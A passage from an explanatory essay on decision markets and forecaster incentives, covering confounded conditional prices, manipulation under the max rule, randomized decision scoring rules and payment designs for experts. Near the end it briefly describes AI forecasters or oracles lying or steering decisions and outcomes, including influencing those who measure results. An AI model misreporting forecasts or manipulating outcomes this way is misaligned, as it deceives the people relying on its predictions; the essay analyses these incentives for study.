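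0.5 × (0.50 − 0.60) + 0.25 × (1.00 − 0.60) = 0.05.

The trader has caused the worse coin to win and still expects to gain 5 cents.

Hanson agrees that both versions distort prices and that basing a decision on them would be a mistake. He recommends announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders don't have to worry that later information will affect it. If the decision maker doesn't know when that time will come, he would open a new market just before each possible date, with the options of flipping coin A, flipping coin B or waiting. The price of flipping coin B today would then be 59 cents, because no news could arrive between the trade and the flip. If the truth about coin B is sure to come out and waiting costs nothing, waiting is worth 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0.60, or about 84 cents, so the market would correctly price waiting highest.

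*Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organiser should measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before that period. A company choosing between suppliers could do this, but it would be harder in a crisis or when other people control the timing of the news.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

Dynomight also claimed to have proved that no payment rule can fix the problem. The theorem considers a single market. A trader pays x for a contract, the final market price is y and the outcome is z. The trader receives f(x, y, z), which can be any function at all, except that the organiser refunds the bet when the final price is below a fixed level c:

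f(x, y, z) = x whenever y < c.

Two traders hold different beliefs that meet four conditions:

1. Both give the same probability, above zero, to a final price below c.
2. Both give the same joint probabilities to prices and outcomes when the final price is at least c.
3. They expect different average outcomes when the final price is below c.
4. Each cares only about the expected payment.

Suppose both traders see a 50 percent chance that the market will close above 50 cents, and both expect the coin to land heads 60 percent of the time if it does. If the market closes lower, the first trader expects heads 40 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Overall, the first trader gives heads a 50 percent chance and the second gives it 40 percent. But they disagree only about cases in which both would get a refund, so they expect the same payment under any payment rule. They would therefore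 bid the same amount, and their bids could not reveal both overall probabilities.

The first published version required only that the two traders expect the same average outcome above c. A reader noticed that a payment rule could depend on more than the average, so Dynomight replaced that requirement with the second condition above.

The proof is correct under these assumptions, but it shows less than its use in the debate suggests. It concerns what a trader believes about the coin before the market closes, averaged over every possible closing price. The organiser needs to know whether to flip the coin at the actual closing price. In the example, both traders agree that flipping the coin is a good idea when the price is high. The theorem does not show that the market will choose the wrong action, and a market with two coins has a second price to represent the alternative. Dynomight replied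 that the proof still works if the level c is random, such as the price of the other coin. That extends the result about beliefs, but it is still not a result about choices. The version with the random closing date is better evidence that choices can go wrong.

### Deciding at random, and counting the right bets

The theorem does not cover random decisions, because they break its refund rule. Suppose the organiser sometimes flips the coin whatever its price, and counts bets only on those occasions. The two traders now expect payments based on 0.5 and 0.4, so they bid differently. Hanson proposed such a scheme in 2006, in which the decision maker would roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Only prices conditional on a double one would be used for advice.

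It is essential that bets count only when chance makes the decision. The board example shows what happens otherwise:

| How the board decides and which bets count | Price for replacing | Price for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Board decides, all bets on the action taken count | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Coin flip decides 5 percent of the time, all bets on the action taken count | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Coin flip decides 5 percent of the time, only bets on those occasions count | 0.65 | 0.55 |

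If all bets on the action taken count, replacing the chief would have the higher price only if a coin flip made more than 75 percent of the decisions. *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, a defence of decision markets, claims that real markets already capture some of a decision's effect because people and institutions sometimes act at random. This is true in principle, but the second row shows that ordinary unpredictability may let markets capture very little of the effect. The post's main, stricter proposal is to cancel the market 99.9 percent of the time and decide at random the other 0.1 percent, which raises questions of cost and manipulation that belong to the theory of randomized decisions.

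*Decision Selection Bias* suggests a milder variant, randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted, so that an organisation never has to adopt a change it believes is bad. A commenter asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the board example shows that it would. If bets on keeping the chief count whenever the board keeps him, their price only falls from 0.75 to about 0.73. If they count only when a random rejection overrules a decision to replace him, the price is 0.35. That is lower than the 0.55 from a coin flip because nine in ten of these cases involve a firm in trouble. But it is the right price to compare with the 0.45 for replacing the chief, and the difference gives the correct benefit of 10 points.

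Hanson has suggested looking at markets conditional on a very close election result, because luck largely determines who wins such a race. Anders_H compared this to regression discontinuity, a statistical method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff.

### The charge that futarchy is parasitic

In January 2026 another critic argued that letting a market make the decision could create confounding even without outside news. Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The statue is a waste of money, but traders believe the market would approve it only in good times. Approval then signals a strong economy, so shares that pay according to future welfare are worth more if the city builds the statue.

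Suppose welfare is 1.0 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue reduces it by 0.05. If the market approves the statue 60 percent of the time in good times and 40 percent of the time in bad times, expected welfare is 0.75 given approval and 0.70 given rejection. The market therefore approves a harmful policy. It could also reject a useful rescue package if traders took approval as a sign that a crisis was coming.

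The critic thinks such beliefs sustain themselves. If approval coincides with good times, a trader with good news about the economy can put all their money into the approval market with little risk of a refund. The trader profits while the city pays for the statue, so the critic calls futarchy parasitic on the organisations it governs.

The mathematics behind this argument assumes that approval is more likely in good times, without deriving this from how traders behave. If prices reflect all of the traders' news about the economy by the close, traders learn nothing more about it from approval. Both prices then include the same estimate of the economy and differ only by the statue's cost, so the market rejects the statue. The argument therefore works only if traders still hold private news at the close that prices do not reflect. This is plausible when information is scattered, but nobody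 has shown that traders would settle on the belief that approval signals good times. The opposite belief, that cities build bulls in desperation, would be equally self-sustaining.

The critic's only evidence from an organisation's own markets comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s let employees bet on whether proposed car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features with low or middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The critic suspects that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. This explanation fits the data poorly, because confounded prices are still accurate when the condition is met, and Ford's were not. The economists who studied the markets also learned that some features may never have been tested with customers, so Ford may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero.

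### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long disagreed about which of the two probabilities a rational person should use. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the person takes it, so it uses P(outcome | action). *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes, so it uses P(outcome | do(action)). Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, because a decision maker who follows conditional prices is choosing by P(outcome | action).

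Newcomb's problem shows the difference. In Naito and Shirado's game, Box B was full only if an AI had predicted that the player would give up the guaranteed dollar in Box A. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the player consults two markets on whether Box B is full, one for each choice. The price is 0.9 in the market for taking one box and 0.1 in the market for taking both. That accuracy is above the game's two-thirds threshold, so a player who follows the prices takes one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in Box B.

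A commenter on *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* worked out what happens when bets count only after a random choice. If the predictor cannot foresee the random choices, it fills the box according to what the player normally does. Both markets then have the same price, so the player takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and Box B is empty. If the predictor can foresee the random choices, the prices are 1 and 0, and the player takes one box. Randomization therefore does not always reproduce causal decision theory, although few real decisions involve such a predictor.

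The commenter also noticed that the labels can be misleading. Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree about everyday choices, but confounded markets go wrong even in everyday cases such as dismissing a chief executive. This is because a person who follows evidential decision theory uses everything they know. A director who knows that the firm is in trouble would compare 0.4 with 0.3 and replace the chief. A director who knows that the firm is not in trouble would compare 0.9 with 0.8 and also replace the chief. The market's prices are a bad guide because they reflect the conditional probabilities of outsiders, who treat the board's decision as news about the firm. When Dynomight asked whether prices converge on causal probabilities, Hanson declined to say which kind a decision maker needs, and maintained only that the bets and the decision should use the same kind.

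Someone can make the same mistake without betting. A consultant who saw only the records of many firms like the one in the example would find success rates of 45 percent after a replacement and 75 percent without one, and would advise every board to keep its chief. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) proves that a learner who repeats whatever has gone well before ends up following evidential decision theory, and applies the result to simple decision-making policies used in AI.

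## The incentive to steer the decision, and randomizing to remove it

Confounding can mislead a decision maker even when every forecaster is honest. Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a reason to lie, even when they know exactly what each action would achieve, because the decision maker can check only the forecast for the action it takes.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the standard example in 2010, and Hudson retells it. A client must choose between action 1, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and action 2, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The client follows the *max rule*, which means taking the action with the best forecast, and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score.

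| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The lie raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.131 and halves the client's chance of success. The forecast for action 2 is accurate, so a client who checked the forecaster's record over hundreds of such decisions would find nothing wrong.

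The forecaster prefers action 2 only because its result is easier to predict. If the two actions succeeded with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the better action would also be the more predictable one, and honest forecasts would score higher. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the forecaster's interest conflicts with the client's whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1, as they always do when both actions are more likely to fail than succeed.

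### Symmetric scores and the max rule

Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule can solve this problem for a client who follows the max rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any payment. The Brier and logarithmic scores are symmetric. The result holds even if the client requires only that it takes the best action, that the forecast for this action is honest, and that the forecaster has no reason to lie about the others.

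If the payment depends only on the forecast for the action taken, the example is close to a proof. An honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the probability of success. Under a symmetric rule, the curve has the same shape on both sides of one half, so its lowest point is there, as under the Brier score. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5, so it gives an honest forecaster the worst possible expected score, and Action 2 gives a better one under every such rule.

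An asymmetric rule can remove the conflict. If the client uses the Brier score and adds a bonus of 1 for success, honest reporting has an expected score of 0.25 and the lie only 0.0625. But the client must then put a value on each outcome, which is much harder when a policy could have thousands of different results. Hudson values symmetry in scoring AI systems because people find it difficult to specify everything they care about.

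### The last trader in a decision market

Such a bonus has no effect on what traders earn in a market that uses Hanson's *market scoring rule*. The market has a current forecast that any trader may replace, and it pays each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. A bonus for success is part of both scores, so it cancels out.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. The last trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80 percent. If this trader honestly raises A's forecast to 70 percent, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing because they did not improve B's forecast.

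Suppose the trader also cuts B's forecast to 65 percent. The manager then hires A, the worse developer, and under the Brier score the trader can expect to earn 0.01, the square of the error it corrected in A's forecast. The false forecast for B is never scored. This works only if the trader trades last, because a later trader could expect to earn 0.0225 by restoring B's forecast to 80 percent.

A trader in this position wants the client to take the action whose forecast the trader has improved most, whether or not that action is predictable. Every strictly proper score gives the trader this incentive, because correcting a wrong forecast always earns a positive payment in expectation, while confirming a right one earns nothing. Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm's result for markets with the max rule therefore covers all scoring rules, including asymmetric ones.

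The same motive can prevent the market from correcting a mistake. Suppose traders have put action 2 at 0.6 when its true chance is 0.25, while action 1 is correctly at 0.5. A trader who only corrects the error makes the client switch to action 1 and earns nothing. A trader who also pushes action 1 down to 0.2 keeps the client on action 2 and can expect to earn 0.1225.

### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

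Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by making the decision partly random and adjusting the payment to match:

1. Before anyone forecasts, the client announces a rule that turns the final forecasts into a probability for each action. Every action must have some positive probability whatever the forecasts are, a condition known as *full support*.
2. The forecasters report a probability of success for each action.
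3. The client draws an action at random with the probabilities that the rule gives.
4. Once the result is known, the client calculates the ordinary score of the forecast for the action taken, and divides it by the probability that action had.

They call a payment rule of this kind, which uses the forecasts, the action and the outcome, a *decision scoring rule*. Write d₁ and d₂ for the probabilities of the two actions, and s₁ and s₂ for the expected ordinary scores of their forecasts. The forecaster's expected payment is

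d₁ × (s₁/d₁) + d₂ × (s₂/d₂) = s₁ + s₂.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. All it can do is make each forecast as good as possible.

In this example, a client chooses the action with the better forecast with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent probability. The table compares the honest report with the lie that put action 1 at 0.2.

| How the client decides and pays | Honest report | Lie |
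|---|---|---|
| Max rule, ordinary score | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| 90/10 draw, ordinary score | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| 90/10 draw, score divided by probability | −1.255 | −1.478 |

In the second row, the lie still scores better, so randomizing is not enough unless the client also adjusts the payment. In the third, honesty totals −0.693 − 0.562, while the lie totals −0.916 − 0.562, because reporting 0.2 for an event with probability 0.5 has an expected score of −0.916. A 60/40 or 99/1 draw would give the same totals. On average, the forecaster does as well as it would if the client could take both actions and score both forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that every decision market in which honesty is strictly best is equivalent in this sense to a set of ordinary prediction markets, as long as its scoring rule is differentiable.

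Since the draw depends only on the published forecasts and on chance, this method also removes the confounding that news can cause when it arrives before the close. In Dynomight's example, coin B had a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always landed tails. Let the organiser flip it with probability 0.9 if traders learn that it always lands heads, and 0.1 if they learn the opposite. With ordinary refunds, the break-even price would be 93 cents. If the organiser divides profits and losses by the probability of the flip, a buyer who pays x expects

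0.59 × 0.9 × (1 − x)/0.9 − 0.41 × 0.1 × x/0.1 = 0.59 − x,

so the price is the correct 59 cents.

The method does not remove every motive to mislead. A trader who can trade several times may mislead the market early and profit from other people's mistakes later, as in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody has an outside stake in the decision. In the example, the lie lowers the forecaster's score by 0.223 points on average and raises the chance of action 2 from 10 to 90 percent. A forecaster would therefore gain from lying if action 2 were worth more than about 0.28 points to them for other reasons.

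### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that full support is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose that, after some final set of forecasts, the client would never take a certain action. Imagine two forecasters who disagree only about that action. Since the client won't take it, any given report has the same expected payment for both. If the first forecaster does strictly best by reporting honestly, the second does strictly best by making the same report, which would be dishonest for the second. No payment rule can therefore make honesty strictly best for both.

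This excludes only payment rules under which every lie lowers the forecaster's expected payment. A fixed fee, for example, gives forecasters no reason to lie under any decision rule, but no reason to tell the truth either.

The client may rule out unacceptable actions before asking for forecasts. But it cannot rule out an action because the forecasts show it to be terrible, since the action would then have zero probability after some reports. The client must therefore sometimes take even the actions it would most like to avoid after reading the forecasts.

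More elaborate payment rules are possible, including one in which the payment also depends on the forecasts for actions not taken. Chen and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is differentiable and honesty is strictly best, the payment must still vary inversely with the probability of the action taken.

### What small probabilities cost

A client would like to make the chance of a bad action tiny. The calculations below show how this affects an honest forecaster's score in the running example, where action 2 is worse. The average score is −1.255 in every row.

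| Chance of taking action 2 | Client's chance of success | Standard deviation of the score | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.69 | −2.8 |
| 10% | 47.5% | 2.1 | −13.9 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 7.3 | −139 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | 23.3 | −1,386 |

Reducing the chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to the client's chance of success and multiplies the worst score by ten. The proof assumes forecasters care only about their average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk might refuse to take part, or might distort a forecast to avoid a ruinous score.

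Clients run a similar risk, because in a market they owe money to traders who improve a forecast. Chen and colleagues show that the client's possible loss is unlimited if the rule allows an action's probability to come arbitrarily close to zero. They propose a rule called *approx-max*, which randomizes only as much as the client's budget requires. For each action, the client divides the largest ordinary payment it could owe by its budget to get the lowest probability it can afford to give that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the best forecast.

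Suppose each point of the logarithmic score is worth $100 and both forecasts start at 0.5. Traders leave the forecast for action 1 unchanged and move the forecast for action 2 to 0.25. The largest ordinary payment for action 2 is then 100 × (ln 0.75 − ln 0.5), or $40.55, which the client owes if the action fails. With a budget of $1,000, the client must take action 2 about 4.1 percent of the time, and with $10,000, about 0.41 percent. The client expects to pay traders about $13 in either case, so the larger budget mostly serves as a reserve against an unlucky draw. The formula gives a probability of zero to any action whose forecast has not moved, so the client would have to add a small minimum probability to keep full support.

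Hudson points out that in machine learning, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Suppose a system has learned to falsely report 0.2 for action 1, and the client takes the action with the worse forecast once in a thousand decisions. Only those rare decisions produce evidence that the report is false, and their scores are multiplied by 1,000.

### Paying traders through shares

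Under a market scoring rule, a trader who makes a forecast worse owes the client money, and dividing a modest debt by a small probability can make it huge. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) replaces these debts with shares that traders pay for in advance. If the client takes an action that had probability d, each share in the outcome that follows pays 1/d dollars. All other shares, including those for actions the client did not take, pay nothing.

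In the running example with a 90/10 draw, a share in success with action 2 pays $10 if the client takes that action and succeeds. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.25, so the share is worth 25 cents. Its price is still the conditional probability of success, as it was in the market with refunds.

Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders have the same expected payoff as under the scoring rule, and show that the actual payoffs differ by a lottery worth zero on average. The table splits the payoff from buying one share at 25 cents into the scoring-rule payoff and the lottery, ignoring the purchase's small effect on the price.

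| What happens | Probability | Refundable bet, divided by probability | Lottery | Profit on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.9 | $0 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Action 2, success | 0.025 | +$7.50 | +$2.25 | +$9.75 |
| Action 2, failure | 0.075 | −$2.50 | +$2.25 | −$0.25 |

The lottery ticket costs 25 cents and pays $2.50 if the client takes action 2, which exactly covers what the trader would otherwise owe if the action failed. The buyer of a share can lose only the 25 cents already paid, but loses it far more often.

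The client takes over the risk. Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two actions, each with two possible outcomes that start at 50 percent. A trader buys two shares in an outcome of the first action, raising its forecast to 88 percent, and one share in an outcome of the second, raising that forecast to 73 percent. If the draw then gives the first action a 90 percent chance and the second 10 percent, the largest possible losses are as follows:

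| Payment method | Trader's largest loss | Client's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| Shares | 2.05 | 7.95 |

The client's position gets worse with more traders, because the traders can buy any number of shares and no deposit made in advance is sure to cover the payout. Wang and Pfeiffer also describe an arrangement in which traders only sell shares to the client, which caps the client's loss and puts the open-ended risk on the traders. Outside insurers could instead take on the lottery part, though Wang and Pfeiffer acknowledge that the insurers would probably want a fee.

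Traders don't know what a share will pay when they buy it, because the probabilities of the actions depend on the final forecasts. A winning share in action 2 would pay $2 if the draw were even, but $100 if later trades cut the chance of action 2 to 1 percent. The share's expected value is 25 cents in both cases, because the chance of winning falls from 12.5 percent to 0.25 percent. A trader interested only in average profit can therefore ignore the client's rule, as long as it trusts that every action will keep some chance of being chosen. But for a trader paid by the scoring rule, the same change would multiply its possible debt on action 2 by fifty after it had committed itself.

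### A promise to take the worse action

The client has a reason to break its promise because, once it has read the forecasts, it would rather take action 1 even if the draw selects action 2. Chen and colleagues say of their example that a manager who risks hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible", and that practical decision markets will probably need a more credible design. Hudson raises the same objection for very bad actions, and adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A random number generator would set those probabilities exactly, but only if the client followed its result.

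If forecasters doubt that the client will follow the random draw, they again have an incentive to lie. Suppose the client announces a 90/10 draw and divides scores by those probabilities, but forecasters expect it to honour an unfavourable draw only one time in five and otherwise to take the action with the better forecast. The action with the worse forecast then has a 2 percent chance of being taken, but its score is still divided by 10 percent. The lie has a higher expected score (−0.80) than the honest report (−0.87).

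*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for markets that reward traders for revealing their reasoning, describes using market-like systems to make real decisions as "a hard problem" and cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation as an example. Hudson avoids randomizing by scoring several forecasters against each other.

### Choosing which experiments to replicate

A promise to randomize is easier to keep when none of the options is harmful. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), used a market with such a promise to decide which published experiments to repeat. The candidates were 41 social science experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. In the market, 162 social scientists,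 each with tokens worth $50, made 4,412 trades on whether each result would replicate. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The researchers announced in advance that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. Without the random draw, traders would have had no reason to bet on a study they expected to finish in the middle, and they might have tried to move a study they knew about into one of the outer groups. The draw gave each middle study a 2 in 17 chance of being replicated. The researchers divided payoffs by this probability, which multiplied them by 8.5 for the middle studies. If a bet would earn an expected 10 cents on a study in one of the outer groups, the same bet on a middle study would have a 2 in 17 chance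 of earning an expected 85 cents, which also averages 10 cents.

| Group | Studies replicated | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Random draw | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 14 (54%) |

The average price of the 26 studies was 58.5 percent, not far above the 54 percent that replicated. Prices and results had a correlation of 0.505 (p = 0.008). Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because they had set a stricter threshold of 0.005. Replicating the studies with extreme prices also makes a correlation easier to find than among all 41.

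The experiment shows that researchers can run a decision market with full support and inverse-probability payments, and that its prices can carry useful information. It provides much less evidence about whether the payments made traders more honest. In the study's supplement, Holzmeister and colleagues describe their main preregistered test as a "proof of concept" of whether prices predict results. Other tests listed there compare the market with a survey of the same forecasters, but none compares traders who faced the random draw with traders who did not. Only two studies from the middle group were replicated, which is too few to show how accurate prices were where the draw mattered most.

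The researchers had little reason to break their promise, since the random draw only added two replications to the 24 chosen by price. But a manager with one job to fill must turn down the better developer whenever the draw picks the other one.

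## Paying for good results or for honesty alone

A manager who is unwilling to hire the slower developer whenever a random draw selects them can instead change what the forecaster is paid for. The manager can pay for good results, so that the forecaster also benefits from hiring the better developer, or for honesty alone, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision.

### Cancelling a stake the forecaster already has

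*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) starts with experts who have a personal stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster how likely rain is, and will hold a ceremony in the park if the risk is low or rent a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

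Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40 percent and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus $100 times the Brier score, and the kickback is $5. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30 percent loses an average of $1 (100 × 0.1²) by reporting 40 percent but gains the $5 kickback.

Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, which pays a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the expert. The mayor deducts $5 whenever she rents the hall. This cancels the kickback, so only the Brier score influences the forecaster. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best for such an expert has this form. An expert who can check the decision afterwards doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide.

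An expert who is free to refuse might prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor rents the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor must ensure that an honest forecast earns the expert at least $5 on average, whatever she expects to happen. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score can be as low as −0.25, which costs her $25, so the fixed fee must be at least $30. Boutilier advises clients to look for experts whose own interests are small or match the client's.

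If the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between $5 and $7, and deducts $5, the forecaster can still gain up to $2 by lying. Moving the forecast by d costs the forecaster 100d² dollars, so he will move it by at most √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. A lie that small changes the decision only if the honest forecast was fairly close to 40 percent, where the choice of venue matters least. Boutilier therefore suggests scores that punish misreporting most severely near the thresholds where the decision changes.

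The mayor finds out whether it rained whichever venue she picks. A client that can observe the outcome whatever it decides can score even advice it rejected. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) does this by calculating what the recommended action would have been worth. In the running example, however, the client sees only the result of the action it takes. The forecaster who lied in favour of action 2 also had no outside stake to deduct.

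### Selling shares in the result

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) examines which payment rules lead an expert to recommend the best action to a client who always follows the recommendation. The simplest rule gives the expert a stake in the outcome by paying it a fixed share of the result. For example, an expert might believe that action 1 has a 0.5 probability of success and action 2 has a 0.25 probability. If the client pays 100 for success and nothing for failure, the expert expects 50 from action 1 and 25 from action 2, so it does best by recommending action 1. But it would also expect 50 if it reported 0.9 for action 1, so the client learns which action is better but not how likely it is to succeed.

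The client can also learn this by selling the shares at rising prices. Suppose it offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the project succeeds, with the first priced at 1 cent, the second at 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An expert who recommends action 1 knows that each share is worth 50 cents on average, and so buys 50 of them. They cost $12.75 and are worth $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25. An expert who recommends action 2 would buy 25 shares and expect a profit of only $3. The expert therefore recommends action 1, and the client can infer that action's chance of success from the number of shares bought. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some extreme cases, every rule under which honest advice is the expert's best strategy involves giving or selling the expert shares in this way, although the price schedule can vary.

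If the shares are very small, this schedule pays 50 times the Brier score plus 50 for success, which is a scaled version of the Brier score with a bonus that removed the conflict in the running example. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest when the chance of success is one half. Before scaling, adding the bonus makes the expected score equal to the square of that chance, so it never falls as the chance rises. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, for any proper rule, the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score must be convex and must never fall as the client's expected utility rises. They derive this from a general theorem in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash.

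The slope of the curve is the number of shares the expert holds. The curve never falls, so the expert can never hold a negative number of shares and profit from failure, but traders in a decision market can sell shares in action 1 and gain if it fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the ban on negative holdings to several experts, provided that any one of them might still have information that overturns what the others said. In that setting, the client also cannot base an expert's pay on how much the expert's information changed the decision, and may have to pay an expert whose information turned out to be useless.

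These rules can also work when the client knows something the expert does not, as when the board knew whether its firm was in trouble. The expert submits a recommendation for each case and receives shares that pay only if that case occurs. Since replacing the chief executive helped in both cases, the expert would recommend it in both. When the board pays the expert, it must disclose whether the firm was in trouble.

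### What the advice leaves out

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can reward an expert for revealing the expected utility of the recommended action, but not for revealing anything else about its results. This limit matters only when there are more than two possible results. If a project can only succeed or fail, its expected utility determines its chance of success.

Suppose a project will be worth $0, $50 or $100. One action guarantees $50, and another has equal chances of $0 and $100. Honest advice must earn the same expected payment for both actions. If it earned more for the safe action, the expert would still recommend that action after the gamble had improved slightly and become the better choice.

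A third report might give $0 a chance of 25 percent, $50 a chance of 50 percent and $100 a chance of 25 percent. The average is again $50, so if this report is true, it must earn the same expected payment as the other two. Its probabilities are an equal mix of those for the safe action and the gamble, so that payment is the average of what the report would earn if the safe action's probabilities were true and what it would earn if the gamble's were. Neither amount can be higher than the payment for honesty, and their average equals that payment, so both must equal it. An expert who recommends the gamble can therefore report a 25 percent chance of getting nothing, when the real chance is 50 percent, without lowering the expected payment.

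The client learns even less about the actions it does not take. Boeken and colleagues show that if the client asks for a forecast for each action and always takes the one that looks best, the forecasts for the others can affect a proper payment only by changing which action looks best. In the running example, a forecaster that honestly reports 0.5 for action 1 can report 0.25 or 0.01 for action 2 and earn the same. The client learns only that action 2 is no better than action 1, so if action 1 becomes unavailable, it has no reliable estimate of whether action 2 is worth taking. Randomizing the decision would give the forecaster a reason to report both chances honestly.

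### Adding a reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues add an accuracy score that is too small to compensate the forecaster for a bad decision. Suppose the client measures its utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a strictly proper score with the same range. It must also know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. It then pays the forecaster

utility + Δ × accuracy score.

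A forecaster that causes the wrong decision loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy. Among forecasts that lead to the right decision, only those that are honest about the chosen action maximize the accuracy score.

In the running example, success is worth 1 and the gap between the actions is 0.25, so the client could set Δ at 0.2. Adding 1 to the Brier score puts it between 0 and 1.

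| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Expected utility | Expected accuracy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.413 |

The forecaster now loses money if it exaggerates the chance of success for action 1, and loses much more if it gets the client to switch to action 2. It still loses nothing for a false report about action 2 as long as the client takes action 1.

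With more than two possible results, this rule rewards an expert for revealing the risks that Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules leave out. The two theorems are compatible because Oesterheld and Conitzer require a rule to work whatever the expert believes, including when two actions are almost equally good and even a tiny reward for accuracy could change the recommendation. Boeken and colleagues exclude those cases by assuming a gap between how good the actions are. They suggest this may be reasonable for a choice such as whether to perform a risky operation or launch a bold marketing campaign. But a client who needs an expert to say which action is better may have little basis for estimating the gap.

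A client that cares only about success or failure can avoid the problem by paying 100 for success plus k times the Brier score, with k at most 100. The forecaster's expected pay then never falls as the probability of success rises, so the client does not need to know the gap.

The logarithmic score needs more care because it has no lower limit, which also puts it outside the theorem's assumptions. If the client pays 100 for success plus k times the logarithmic score, the forecaster's expected payments in the running example are

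- honest report: 50 − 0.693k
- lie that switches the client to action 2: 25 − 0.562k.

The lie lowers expected utility by 25 and gains 0.131k in accuracy, so the forecaster benefits from it only if k is above about 191. But the client must choose k before it knows the probabilities. If it knows only that the two chances of success differ by at least 25 percentage points, it must allow for the case where action 1 succeeds 25 percent of the time and action 2 never does. The lie then gains almost 0.562k, so k must be no more than about 44. With k = 44, a forecaster that reports 0.6 for action 1 when the truth is 0.5 loses only about 0.9 on average, in a payment that varies by 100 depending on the result. The forecaster still does best by being honest, but an expert has little reason to spend time refining the estimate.

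### The forecaster's interest in success

A client that pays for results must specify and measure what it values. A hospital might pay an AI system for each patient who goes home within a week. The system would then have a reason to recommend treatments that shorten hospital stays, even if more patients relapse later. It could honestly report the chance of an early discharge and still give bad advice, because the hospital left relapses out of the payment.

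A share in the results also gives the forecaster a reason to bring them about. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that reports 0.5 earns the same whether the project succeeds or fails. If the client adds 100 for success, that forecaster earns 100 more if the project succeeds than if it fails. A firm may want a human consultant to have such a stake, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a firm that gives an expert some of its shares. That incentive is much less attractive in an oracle, which is meant only to predict. Training on results would reward an AI for any influence over them, including influence over the people who measure them.

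An AI might have a reason to lie even if it could influence results only through its forecasts. If a pessimistic forecast would discourage a project's staff, a forecaster with a share in the project does better by overstating its prospects. Boeken and colleagues prove that a utility share can guarantee honesty only if the target is forecast-invariant, meaning that the forecast does not affect it. In this example the forecast affects the project's outcome, so a utility share cannot guarantee honesty.

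### Charging only for the error

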